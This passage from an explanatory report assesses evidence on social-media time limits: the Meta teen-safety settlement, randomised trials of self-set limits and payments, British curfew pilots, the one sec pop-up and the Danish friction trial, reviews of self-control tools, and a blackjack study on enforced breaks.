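An injunction will prohibit Meta from making further false, misleading or deceptive statements, according to the California Attorney General's Office. This could matter as much as the audit, because US consumer protection law can treat a true statement as deceptive if an omission makes it misleading. Meta's most misleading wellbeing figure, the 90% keep rate for Take a Break, appears to have been accurate.

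Similar statements will be easy to make about the new limits. "Every teenage account now has a two-hour limit by default" and "no teenager can switch off the limit" would both be true in each of the example's last three rows. Parents might reasonably take either statement to mean that heavy users have cut down. To avoid misleading them, a company could publish the change in average total time beside the number of accounts with the limit, and state whether the average includes teenagers whose parents lifted the limit.

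The injunction will be easier to enforce if the auditor collects data on effects. Without that data, the attorneys general could show that Meta had left something out but not how much the omission mattered.

### Critics and defenders

Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, calls the changes "more comprehensive than any court has ordered so far" and credits Meta with being the first major platform to agree to a full settlement on young people's safety. This is persuasive as a claim about scope, because the settlement combines a lock, a night block, age checks and an outside auditor, whereas Meta's earlier tools mostly left the decision to the teenager. Take a Break failed because hardly anyone turned it on, and the new default removes that problem.

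Critics wanted the settlement to go further. New Mexico, which did not join it, had its own case against Meta, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the national deal was weaker than his state's. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack, in *The Meta settlement is a start*, argue that the settlement is not enough to create real change. ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from other critics. Calvert replies, in effect, that no party to a settlement gets everything it wanted and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied.

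That describes settlements fairly, but it doesn't answer the complaint. The limit allows two hours a day, or 14 hours a week, and three of the five teenagers in the example could double their use without exceeding it. Someone who thinks that infinite scroll or personalised recommendations are the problem will not be reassured by a lock that starts only after two hours of exposure to them. According to Tech Policy Press, the settlement does offer teenagers an optional feed without personalisation, but Instagram's experience suggests that few will choose it.

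The payments give Meta no direct reason to make the limits work better. Minnesota puts the total at between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on what other companies do. The amount Meta owes does not depend on how much teenagers' use falls.

### The terms that depend on TikTok and YouTube

On the day of the settlement, Meta called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. According to Meta's explanation, quoted by IAPP, it will pay about 30% of the total, or $5.3 billion, only if both companies introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks, and each makes a matching payment. Half of the $5.3 billion depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. The sum is slightly more than the gap between Minnesota's two totals, probably because it includes the agreement with Texas. Minnesota also names Snapchat among the companies that would have to join, so the tighter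 limits may depend on more companies than the extra money does.

Meta is therefore asking for something that would cost it billions of dollars and halve its time limit. It may fear losing teenagers to apps without a lock. If rivals accept the same rules, teenagers would spend less time on Meta's apps, but Meta would keep its position in the market. A less generous explanation is that Meta risks little by asking, because TikTok and YouTube are unlikely to volunteer for payments of that size, and a refusal lets Meta blame them if teenagers' screen time doesn't fall. Both explanations could be true, and the request itself doesn't help decide between them.

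The one-hour figure would not be new for TikTok, which has had a 60-minute limit for teenagers since 2023, but the rules on who can lift it would change. Average use among the five teenagers falls to 72 minutes with a two-hour limit that holds for everyone, but only to 86 minutes with a one-hour limit that the heaviest user's parent has lifted for that teenager.

If all the companies joined, the new limits would last ten years, twice as long as the audit Fortune describes, unless the auditor's term were also extended. The limits would apply separately to each company's apps, so a teenager with an hour each for Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube could spend four hours a day on them without exceeding any limit. If "each platform" means that Instagram and Facebook get an hour apiece, the total would be five hours, and a teenager who uses both would have two hours a day on Meta's apps, the same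 as before.

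## A randomised trial of limits that people set for themselves

Researchers outside a company can measure the effect of a time limit if volunteers let them record phone use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022, *American Economic Review*) reports a trial of this kind with about 2,000 American adults. Over twelve weeks, people who could set their own limits spent 22 minutes a day less on the apps under study than people who could not, a reduction of 16%. TikTok measured a reduction of 1.4% for its 60-minute limit. The limits themselves explain part of the gap, and the way people came to set them probably explains much of the rest.

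### Sample, software and timetable

The three economists recruited participants in March and April 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use or social media, so the advertisements did not especially appeal to people who wanted to cut down. Participants had to be aged 18 to 64, live in the United States and regularly use only one smartphone, an Android. After a first survey, the economists dropped people who already used an app to limit their phone use or who failed checks on data quality. They then randomly assigned 2,126 people and analysed the 1,933 who finished. Only 5.6% dropped out after learning which group they were in, perhaps because they had read a warning just beforehand that leaving later "can really damage the entire study".

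Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an app that a software company wrote for the trial. Every five seconds while the screen was on, it logged which app the person was using, but not what they viewed in it. The main outcome was time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Before the trial, these took up 153 of the 333 minutes a day that participants spent on their phones.

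A random 60% of participants could use Phone Dashboard to set a daily limit for any app. Phone Dashboard warned them five minutes and one minute before they reached a limit, then blocked the app. If they asked for more time, some could carry on at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some could not extend the limit at all, depending on a further random assignment. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. In a survey, people reported how long they wanted to spend on each of the six apps and were encouraged to set matching limits, but this was optional and they were not paid for doing it.

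In a separate draw, the economists picked 25% of participants and offered them $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. That works out at $2.50 for each hour saved. The economists announced the offer three weeks before it began, to see whether people would start cutting down early, and kept logging use for six weeks after it ended.

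### What the limits and the payments did

About 89% of the people offered limits set at least one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. The 22-minute reduction is an intention-to-treat effect, so it is an average over everyone offered limits, including those who never set one. The reduction was 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 19 in the final week, six weeks after the last survey.

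If people had kept strictly to their limits and otherwise used their phones as before, they would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day. They achieved about 42% of that reduction, falling short mainly because they asked for more time. The equivalent figure for TikTok's limit was about 3%.

The payments had a larger effect, part of which outlasted them:

| Three weeks from | Situation of the paid group | Use compared with the unpaid group, minutes a day |
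|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Knew that payment was coming | −5 |
| 25 May | Earned $2.50 for each hour saved | −56 |
| 15 June | Payments had ended | −19 |
| 6 July | Payments had ended | −12 |

Allcott and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence of habit, since people who had used the apps less for three weeks went on using them less after they were no longer paid to. Participants had predicted this quite accurately, but they hardly cut down before the paid weeks, although doing so should have made those weeks easier.

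The trial also gives some evidence that people wanted the reduction, which a fall in minutes alone cannot show. People with limits were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep them for three more weeks. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they meant to. Effects on general wellbeing were small, at 0.09 standard deviations for the payments and 0.04 for the limits, and the second figure could easily be due to chance.

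### How these limits differed from a company's

Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let people override a limit at once, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song note in their policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026). Four of the five versions in the trial did not. The case for a delay is that temptation fades quickly. Someone who wants ten more minutes of Instagram now may not want them if they have to wait twenty minutes. A delay also lets people with a real need get past the limit eventually, when they might otherwise abandon the tool.

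That reasoning is plausible, but the 22-minute figure combines all five versions, so it does not show how much the delay contributed. The economists are comparing the versions in a separate paper with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer. Some apps impose a similar wait before opening another app, and the next section covers a test of one. The next-day rule for changing limits may also have mattered, because nobody could raise a limit at 11 p.m. and keep scrolling. People also chose their own limit for each app, whereas TikTok gave every teenager the same 60 minutes.

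Because the trial measured use on the phone and not in a company's records, the average still counts people who delete Instagram halfway through. The log also covers every other app, so it can show whether people moved their time elsewhere. But the trial was small. The margin of error on the limits' effect in the first three weeks was about four minutes either way, so the trial would probably have missed an effect like TikTok's minute and a half.

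Phone Dashboard earned nothing from people's time on social media, and no one had set a rule that its limits must be redesigned if they reduced use too much. Gentzkow, one of the economists, disclosed paid consulting for Amazon and litigation consulting for clients including Facebook. Neither seems likely to push a researcher towards finding that people use Facebook more than they want to.

### From 24 minutes to 31% of use

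The trial's best-known result is that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using the apps more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. They estimated the 31% with an economic model that combines the results for limits with those for payments. Readers can work through the main version of the model by hand.

The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, and the calculation starts from that figure. In the model, this is the whole immediate effect of self-control problems, as if the limits removed those problems completely and did nothing else.

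The effects of the payments can then be used to estimate habit. The payments cut use by 55.9 minutes a day while they lasted and by 19.2 in the following three weeks, so each minute cut in one period reduced use in the next by about 0.34 minutes. In the three weeks after that, use was still 12.3 minutes a day lower. The earlier 19.2-minute reduction accounts for about 6.6 of those minutes (0.34 × 19.2). The other 5.7 must have carried over directly from the paid weeks, which is 0.10 for each minute originally cut. If the carry-over keeps shrinking at the same rate, each minute cut directly reduces later use by about 0.49 minutes in total (0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 and so on).

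Now suppose that self-control problems disappeared for good, and call the eventual reduction in daily use *D*. It would consist of the immediate 24.3 minutes plus the effect of weaker habits, which is 0.49 minutes for each minute of *D*:

*D* = 24.3 + 0.49 × *D*

Solving this gives *D* = 24.3 ÷ 0.51, or about 48 minutes, which is 31% of the 153 minutes that people used the apps before the trial. About half of this estimate is therefore a measured effect, and the model adds the other half to account for habit.

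The estimate depends on several assumptions. One is that limits remove all of the self-control problem. This is cautious, because people often asked for more time, but some participants may have set limits to please the researchers, which would push the estimate up. Two others are that habits fade at a steady rate, which is estimated from only three periods, and that each extra dollar of payment cuts use by the same amount. The model also leaves out the influence of friends, although one person's posts give others a reason to log in.

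The weakest assumption seems to be that habits respond to limits as they do to payments. If they did, the limits should have become more effective as people's habits weakened. On the published estimates, the effect should have grown from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to about 41 in the last three. Instead it fell to 19 by the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that habits may work differently with limits, or that people's motivation to use them faded. Most of their alternative versions of the model give estimates above 31%, but these do not remove the problem. The limits reduced use by 16%, and 31% is a reasonable guess at the reduction a perfect and permanent remedy would achieve.

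Individual participants also differ widely from the average. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Limits that people choose for themselves suit these differences better than a single limit for everyone, provided that the most affected people set one.

### Where the time went

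Roughly half the time that the limits saved went to other apps on the same phone. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, but use of other apps rose by 12, so total phone time fell by only about 10 minutes, or 3%. Participants also reported using the six apps for about four more minutes a day on other devices, although that estimate relies on memory and is only marginally significant. If that estimate is right, the limits reduced total use across the apps and devices that the trial covered by only about six minutes a day.

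The payments did not detectably shift use to other apps, and participants reported using the six apps less on their other devices too. Allcott and colleagues do not explain why payments and limits differed in this respect. One possibility is that a person who hits a limit is already holding the phone and looking for something to do, while a person who is earning money by staying off the apps may leave the phone in another room.

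Economists measure substitution with a diversion ratio, the share of the time taken from one activity that goes to another:

diversion ratio = rise in time on the other activity ÷ fall in time on the restricted app

Suppose researchers pay a random group of people to use Facebook less. The paid group spends 40 minutes a day on Facebook and 23 on YouTube, and the unpaid group spends 60 and 20. Facebook use is 20 minutes lower and YouTube use is 3 minutes higher, so the diversion ratio from Facebook to YouTube is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. The ratios from Facebook to all other uses of the time add up to 100%.

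### Paying people to use Facebook or Instagram less

*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, a 2026 University of Chicago working paper by Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, estimates these ratios from two experiments run in June 2023. One covered 3,500 Facebook users and the other 2,768 Instagram users, all American adults with Android phones. For four weeks, a random half of each group earned $4 for every hour they cut their use of the app below a personal baseline, up to $125 a week. The baseline was each person's heaviest week of use in the previous four, rounded up to the next quarter of an hour.

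An app from RealityMine, a company that monitors devices, recorded time spent on everything else on the phone. The payments depended on Meta's own records, which include use on other devices, so nobody could earn money by moving their Facebook use from a phone to a laptop.

In the Instagram experiment, the paid group's use fell from about 42 minutes a day to 17, a drop of 25. Over the same weeks, the unpaid group's use rose from 43 minutes to 51, so the payments lowered use by about 34 minutes a day. Without the unpaid group, a before-and-after comparison would have understated the effect by about a quarter.

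From the second week onwards, the payments cut Facebook use by 56 minutes a day and Instagram use by 35. The time went to these activities:

| Destination | Share of time taken from Facebook | Share of time taken from Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |
| Meta's other app and Snapchat | 6% | 16% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| Web browsers | 10% | 18% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
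| All other apps | 18% | 5% |

For every ten minutes that people cut from Facebook, they spent about six on something else on the same phone. For Instagram, the figure was about seven. The first row, labelled "offline" in the working paper, covers all time off the phone, including television, laptops and games consoles as well as sleep and conversation. Time away from screens must therefore have risen by less than the shares in that row. The estimates are rough, especially for Instagram, where the true off-phone share could plausibly be between zero and 59%.

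These figures are a partial check on Meta's claim that restricted teenagers just switch apps, which is also why some of the settlement terms depend on rival companies. Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube together took up 45% of the time that people cut from Instagram. Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube took up 19% of the time cut from Facebook. Some people clearly do move to a rival, but these adults spent most of the freed time elsewhere. Teenagers, whose friends may all be on one or two apps, could behave differently.

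All nine economists had worked on Meta's behalf in an antitrust case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, though Meta did not fund the working paper. Meta argued in that case that it competes with anything that takes up people's time, so evidence that people left Facebook for games or YouTube, rather than for Snapchat or Instagram, would help it. The raw results are hard to skew because the trial used random assignment and an outside tracking app, but the analysis is slightly easier to skew. When Goodman and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble Meta's users, the diversion ratio from Instagram to Facebook fell from 21% to 13%, which helped Meta's argument. They had a sound reason to reweight, since the sample had too many people who used both apps.

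Payments moved a lot of time to other apps in 2023 but no detectable amount in 2020, most likely because the 2020 payments applied to six apps together, including YouTube and web browsers. The 2023 payments applied to only one app, so people could switch freely to any other. Facebook, Snapchat, YouTube and browsers took 53% of the time cut from Instagram, and the 2020 offer would have discouraged use of all four. A limit on a single app will probably lose more of its effect to substitution than a limit that covers many.

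An auditor also can't apply these ratios directly to a time limit, because the 2020 trial found that limits and payments shifted time differently. The 2023 figures are a reason to measure other apps and devices, and a rough guide to where to look.

### Tests of caps and curfews with British teenagers

In most published randomised trials, researchers ask people to quit social media for a few weeks, according to *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026). Trials that cap teenagers' use are newer, and two British projects differ considerably in design.

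The UK government tested restrictions in 309 families with children aged 13 to 17. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes three interventions, each lasting a month: a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the removal of chosen apps. The government's earlier announcement, *Children and parents to pilot social media bans, time limits and curfews* (2026), described a six-week trial with four groups and a daily cap of one hour. The 15-minute limit applied to each app, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, so a teenager with five apps could still spend 75 minutes a day on them.

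Teenagers in all three groups reported better sleep, better concentration and more time to study, according to ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*. Families found the curfew the easiest to maintain, and many kept it afterwards. Removing the apps brought the largest reported gains in focus but disrupted teenagers' social lives the most.

This was a qualitative study based on interviews before and after the pilot, so it is useful for learning how families coped but is weak evidence of how much use fell. All three groups had a restriction, so there was no unrestricted group for comparison. This is a serious problem because the pilot ran in May, when many 16- and 18-year-olds in Britain are revising for national exams and would be studying more anyway.

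In July, the government announced plans for a voluntary curfew from midnight to 6am for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026). The curfew that families had tested ran from 9pm to 7am, so even a reliable finding about it would not apply directly to the government's plan. Because teenagers could decline the curfew, it also raises the question of how many would use it, as Take a Break did.

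The other project is a randomised trial among pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, northern England. An app on their phones will limit social media to a planned total of one hour a day and block it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., but will not restrict messaging apps such as WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. The restrictions last six weeks, according to Yorkshire & Humber ARC's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford*, and apply to whole school year groups chosen at random. The trial does not appear to have reported results yet.

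Assigning whole year groups addresses a weakness of the American trials. A 14-year-old who has a limit when her friends do not will miss their conversations, which gives her a strong reason to get round it. She misses less if the whole year has the limit. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* argues that group trials are better for judging public policy, because a trial of scattered individuals leaves the social world around them unchanged. A trial of individuals is still the right guide for one person deciding whether to set a limit.

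*The In Real Life (IRL) Trial*, an entry in the ISRCTN public register of trials, lists anxiety as the main outcome in Bradford. A fall in anxiety would be important, but it would not show how many minutes the cap saved. Because the restrictions apply to smartphones, researchers would also need to ask about laptops and tablets to find out whether pupils had just switched to another device.

### Volunteers, payment and short duration

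The final sample in the American limits trial was younger, more educated and more female than American adults in general, and it came from the about 26,000 people who clicked on advertisements seen by almost 3.3 million. But participants were not especially keen to cut down. At the start, only 23% said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, and 42% thought they used their phone the right amount. Reweighting the sample to look more like the country increased the estimated effect of self-control problems, but it cannot correct for whatever makes someone willing to let researchers log their phone use.

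The guided set-up matters more. Nearly everyone set a limit because a survey led them through it, and Allcott and colleagues expect that just offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. If the tool were in a settings menu and reached only 1.8% of users, as Take a Break did, the average time saved across all users would be about 27 seconds a day, even if those who used it saved as much as people who set limits in the trial. The trial is therefore better evidence for prompting people to choose a limit, as the 2026 brief recommends, than for adding another optional tool.

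The trial also included nobody under 18. Results were similar for participants under 30, but their average age was 24. Teenagers may want limits less than adults do, and according to the brief, other measures may suit them better.

Participants got up to $30 for completing surveys and keeping Phone Dashboard installed, whether or not they could set limits, so this money cannot explain the difference between the groups. Payment matters more for the estimates that rely on paying people to cut their use, namely the habit half of the 31% and the diversion ratios. Few companies will pay people to leave, and someone working towards a weekly sum may organise their day differently from someone a lock has just interrupted.

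The trial's length is the hardest objection to answer. Twelve weeks is long for an academic trial but shorter than the year Facebook needed to see its notification result reverse. The limits' effect was slowly shrinking. At the same pace it would disappear within about nine more months, but it might equally have levelled off at 15 minutes. The trial was also too short to detect a slow gain in retention like the one in the invented app.

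Researchers would struggle to keep 2,000 volunteers and their phones in a trial for several years, but a company can easily run a trial that long on its own users. Goodman and colleagues also analyse an experiment in which Meta has withheld advertisements from a random group of Facebook users since April 2013. By January 2023 the group had about 2.2 million members, and they spent 9% more time on Facebook than users who saw advertisements, counting inactive users. Meta gives up advertising revenue from all of them. Withholding a daily limit notice from a similar group for a year would cost it far less.

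## A pop-up that delays opening an app

The limits in the American trial stopped people after they had used an app for a while, whereas a phone app called one sec interrupts people before they start. Users choose the apps they want to open less often, such as Instagram. When they tap Instagram, one sec shows a short message and makes them wait a few seconds, then asks whether they want to continue or leave.

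*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. When the pop-up appeared, users gave up on opening an app 36% of the time. They also made 37% fewer attempts by the end than in the first week. Together, these two changes cut openings by 57%.

Suppose someone tries to open Instagram 100 times in the first week and 63 times in the sixth. A 57% cut leaves 43 openings, so this person gave up on 20 of the 63 attempts. Measuring the cut from 100 attempts assumes that each would have led to a visit without the pop-up. If the person had already given up on 36 attempts in the first week, actual openings fell from 64 to 43, or by about a third. Neither comparison covers the time before people installed one sec, because the app can only record attempts once it is on the phone.

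Two of the three researchers have a stake in the result. Riedel developed one sec, and its website names Grüning as lead scientist. The website also says that the app "reduces app usage by 57%". That figure refers to actual openings, but most readers would take it to mean time, and TIME described it as a cut in attempts to open apps. For time, the study has only participants' own reports that they spent less.

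### Which part of the pop-up works

The researchers tested the parts of the pop-up separately in an online experiment with 500 people, measuring how many viral social media clips they watched. An explicit option to leave reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message did not.

This counts against wellbeing features that consist mainly of advice. A break reminder with a single "OK" button that returns people to their feed leaves out what worked best, the option to leave. An app could easily test this by adding a second button that closes the app. The effect might be smaller in real life, because leaving Instagram may mean missing a message from a friend, whereas people in an experiment lose nothing by skipping a stranger's clip.

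### Fewer openings but longer visits

A trial by a Danish regulator measured minutes as well as openings. For the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), teenagers aged 13 to 17 installed a special version of one sec that recorded when they opened and closed each social media app. After two weeks of ordinary use, the regulator randomly assigned them to one of three pop-ups for four weeks:

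- The waiting group had to wait six seconds every time they opened an app.
- The planning group had to enter how long they intended to stay, and got a reminder when that time was up.
- The reflection group had to answer two questions about their reasons and their mood, but only on every fifth opening.

The waiting group opened social media 59% less often, close to the 57% drop among one sec's own users. But their average visit became 40% longer, and their total time fell by 36%. (These figures come from separate statistical models, so the changes in visits and visit length do not multiply exactly to the change in total time.) The planning group made 38% fewer visits, stayed 27% longer each time and spent 31% less time in total. If one sec's ordinary users also made longer visits, their 57% cut in openings would mean roughly a third less time. That reduction is much smaller than the website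 claims, but far larger than the 1.4% that TikTok measured for its 60-minute limit.

The trial had no group without a pop-up, so the 36% fall is relative to the waiting group's own earlier use. The reflection group can serve as a rough control, because its use fell by only about 7%, which could be chance. Based on the published estimates, waiting cut time by about 31% and planning by about 26%, both relative to the reflection group. The reflection questions may have reduced use slightly, so the true effect of waiting is probably between 31% and 36%. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same trial, reports a 38% fall from the waiting group's earlier use.

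The regulator also found that waiting helped heavy users more, cutting their time by 42%, compared with 30% for light users. Most of this gap probably arose because some people looked like heavy users only due to two unusually busy weeks at the start, and their use would have fallen anyway. The reflection group shows the same pattern, with a 13% fall among heavy users and a 2% rise among light ones. Relative to that group, waiting cut heavy users' time by 33% and light users' by 31%.

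The teenagers reported being as satisfied with social media as before, which suggests they did not much miss the lost time. But the regulator could not check that they had linked every social media app to one sec, and the trial did not track use on laptops or tablets. In the American trial of self-set limits, about half the time saved went to other apps on the same phone, and something similar could have happened here.

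### Who installs the tool and who deletes it

People who choose to install one sec usually want to cut down already. They may also turn off notifications or leave their phone in another room, which makes one sec look more effective than it is. Many probably install it after a week of unusually heavy use, when their use was likely to fall anyway.

The Danish trial reduces this problem because it gave participants a gift card worth about €54 for completing it, so wanting to cut down was not the only reason to take part. It also lost only 8.2% of its participants, and the losses were spread evenly across the three groups. But the participants were still volunteers. Of the 400 teenagers recruited, 88 never got the app working, and the regulator excluded another 43 because of technical errors.

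A useless tool can look effective if people whose use rises are more likely to delete it. Suppose 100 people who each open Instagram 20 times a day install one. Over the next six weeks, half get busy and drop to 10 openings a day, while the other half get bored and rise to 30. The average is still 20. Those whose use rose decide that the tool isn't working, and 40 of the 50 delete it, but only 5 of the others do. The remaining 55 people average 13.6 openings a day ((45 × 10 + 10 × 30) ÷ 55), and the maker can report a 32% reduction. Comparing the same 55 people at the start and the end still shows a 32% reduction, because they all started at 20.

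According to one sec's website, only users who opt in to its studies and fill in surveys at the start and end contribute data. Someone who deletes the app in the third week is unlikely to fill in the final survey.

A longer study has the same weakness. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed the past records of 1,039 people who had used one sec for 13.4 weeks on average. Riedel was also an author. The researchers recruited participants through a banner inside one sec, so people who had deleted the app could not see it. The average for day 200 also covers only people who had kept the app at least that long, so part of any trend may come from a change in who remained.

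Among these users, attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The share of attempts that people abandoned also fell over time. Haliburton and colleagues suggest that people stopped opening apps absent-mindedly, so the remaining attempts were more deliberate. One user reported this, but another had got so used to the wait that it had become "redundant". We can't tell from the records which explanation is more common, partly because, for some users, one sec did not log when they closed an app.

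The researchers treat a gap of more than two days in a user's records as a break from one sec, and about 27% of users had at least one. Attempts to open apps rose just before these gaps, so people may have switched one sec off when they most wanted to scroll. If so, the records leave out some of their heaviest use.

One participant in the study chose one sec "rather than just deleting everything", which hints that it can keep people on social media. Others had already tried deleting apps and had gone back through a web browser, so for them one sec may have replaced a method that did not work. None of these studies measures how many people are in each group.

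### What a review of other tools found

Tests of other self-control tools are mostly smaller and shorter. *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools* (Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2023) reviewed 43 studies that evaluated such tools. The median study had 36 participants and lasted 21 days, and most participants were students. The review counted only seven studies out of 35 that included a comparison group with no tool. Only five studies lasted more than two months, and all five used data from people who had already installed the tool.

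The reviewers combined seven of the studies in a meta-analysis, a calculation that pools results to estimate an average effect. They measured it with Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average time before the tool − average time with it) ÷ standard deviation

The pooled result was a cut in use of 0.47 standard deviations (*g* = 0.47), with a margin of error from 0.27 to 0.68, which the reviewers call a small to medium effect. The standard deviation measures how widely people's use varies. If it is 50 minutes a day, the cut is about 24 minutes. Because the true effect may differ between studies, the reviewers estimate that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.91, or about 2 to 46 minutes in this example.

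Two of the reviewers' choices probably made the average too high. They compared people's use before and during the test, even when a study had a comparison group, so any drop in use that would have happened anyway counted as an effect of the tool. When a study tested several versions of a tool, they included only the most successful one. If a study tests three useless versions, one will usually look helpful by chance.

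The reviewers excluded two studies with extreme results, including one with an implausibly large effect. Their total of 255 participants seems to be a mistake, since the seven studies in their table add up to 232 and the difference of 23 is the size of an excluded study.

Only four studies in the review kept measuring after the researchers removed the tool, and the time people spent on their apps generally crept back almost to its earlier level. Someone who deletes one sec after two months may therefore keep little of the benefit.

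### Which designs have better evidence

Tools generally save more time when they add more friction, according to earlier research cited in *SwitchTube* (2026). *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a review that found strong lockouts work better than notifications, though rigid restrictions often frustrate users. The paper also describes a test of smartwatch prompts in which screen time fell at first, but the reduction shrank within two weeks.

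The evidence for plain reminders is weak. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* (2025) tested easy-to-dismiss prompts that used the iPhone's built-in features, and participants' old habits began to return after a few days. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) reports more favorable results, but its three-week test had only 16 student volunteers.

A reminder that requires a choice did better in a small randomised trial. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) describes a test of Wellspent, an app that fills the screen when a visit exceeds a limit the user has set and asks whether to quit or continue. Of these tests, this one is the closest to a test of a break reminder. The trial lasted three weeks and included 70 iPhone users, half of them without Wellspent. *Effects of an intervention targeting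 social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, which covers other results from the same trial, reports that people with Wellspent spent significantly less time on the apps they found most problematic. They did not report significantly less problematic social media use or significantly more confidence in their self-control.

The table puts the designs in rough order of friction:

| Design | Best available test | Effect on time | Strength of evidence |
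|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | TikTok's internal data on minors | No change, according to Hawai‘i's lawsuit | Weak, with few details public |
| Plain reminder | Small studies of phone prompts | Some early reductions that soon faded | Weak |
| Full-screen reminder with a choice | Wellspent, 70 people, three weeks | Less time on the most problematic apps | Moderate, but small and short |
| Delay before opening, with an option to leave | Danish trial, 269 teenagers, four weeks | About a third less | Fairly good, but no group without a pop-up |
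| Self-set limit that blocks the app | American trial, 1,933 adults, twelve weeks | 16% less | Strongest, though most people could extend their limits |

The last two percentages do not show that a short delay works better than a block. The American average includes people who never set a limit, while everyone in the Danish waiting group had the pop-up each time they opened an app. The Danish participants were also teenagers who averaged more than three hours of social media a day, so they had more time to cut.

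Stronger friction may also lead more people to delete a tool. If a strict lock saves 40 minutes a day for people who keep it, but only 20% do, the average saving across everyone who installed it is 8 minutes. If a short delay saves 25 minutes a day and half keep it, the average is 12.5 minutes. A fair comparison of designs therefore has to include people who stopped using each one.

### Self-control tools need users too

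The makers of these tools also depend on retention. People can use one sec with one app for free but have to pay to use it with more, according to the Danish regulator, so its maker loses income if paying users leave. They may leave in the first week if the tool annoys them, or eventually if it permanently changes their habits and they no longer need it. Its maker therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a tool that helps people but that they continue to need. This incentive is not evidence of what Riedel intended.

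Another self-control app shows how a tool can keep users without helping them limit their use. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (2026) reports that 472 people completed the app's daily check-in, but 252 (53%) received none of its reminders about long stretches of scrolling. They had turned the reminders off or set the threshold too high to trigger them. The study tested whether prompting these people to change their settings would get them to use the reminders again. The number of daily users would be poor evidence that the reminders worked, because more than half of those users were not receiving any at the time.

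The makers of self-control tools should therefore meet the same standard as Meta and TikTok, and report the change in minutes for everyone who installed the tool, including those who later deleted it. To test the app one sec, researchers could ask new users for permission to collect their phone's screen time records for six months, then turn on the pop-up three months late for a randomly chosen half. The phone would keep recording even if someone deleted one sec. Comparing the two groups over the first three months would show how much time the pop-up saves, and the records could also show how many people in each group stopped using Instagram.

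## Enforced breaks in gambling and video games

The pop-up in one sec makes people wait before they open an app. Some gambling sites and video games instead impose a pause in the middle of play. The pause gives players time to reconsider, but it may also make them want to play more than before.

### Why a pause can increase enjoyment

Pleasure tends to fade as an experience goes on, which psychologists call habituation. Nelson and Meyvis (2008) ran six studies on whether a break undoes it, and the blog post *Believe it or not, it’s interruption* quotes their summary. People listened to songs or noises, or sat in a massage chair, either continuously or with a break. Breaks made pleasant experiences more enjoyable and unpleasant ones more irritating. Nelson and Meyvis argue that people were getting used to the sensation, and the pause made it feel fresh again. Yet people avoided breaks in pleasant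 experiences and chose them in unpleasant ones.

A break that increases enjoyment can still reduce total play, because some people will use it to leave. In a hypothetical game, players' enjoyment starts at 10 out of 10 and drops by one point every ten minutes, and they stop when it reaches 6. Without a break, they play for 40 minutes. If a break after 20 minutes restores their enjoyment to 10, those who stay play for another 40 minutes, or 60 in total, while those who leave play for only 20. The break then reduces total play only if more than half of the players leave. If it restores only half of the lost enjoyment, more than a third have to leave.

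### Craving after a break in blackjack

*Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015) measured how much people wanted to continue simulated gambling after a break. In the study, 141 university students played computer blackjack for 15 minutes, the interval after which Instagram must now show teenagers a pause. The researchers randomly assigned them to no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. During the breaks, the screen showed an article about Leonardo da Vinci. All the students then rated their craving to play from 0 to 100 and played for another 15 minutes.

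Average craving was 38.8 after the eight-minute break and 30.1 after the three-minute break. The paper reports an average of 2.4 for the group without a break, but this is probably a misprint, because the paper's statistical tests imply about 20. If the average was about 20, the longer break roughly doubled craving.

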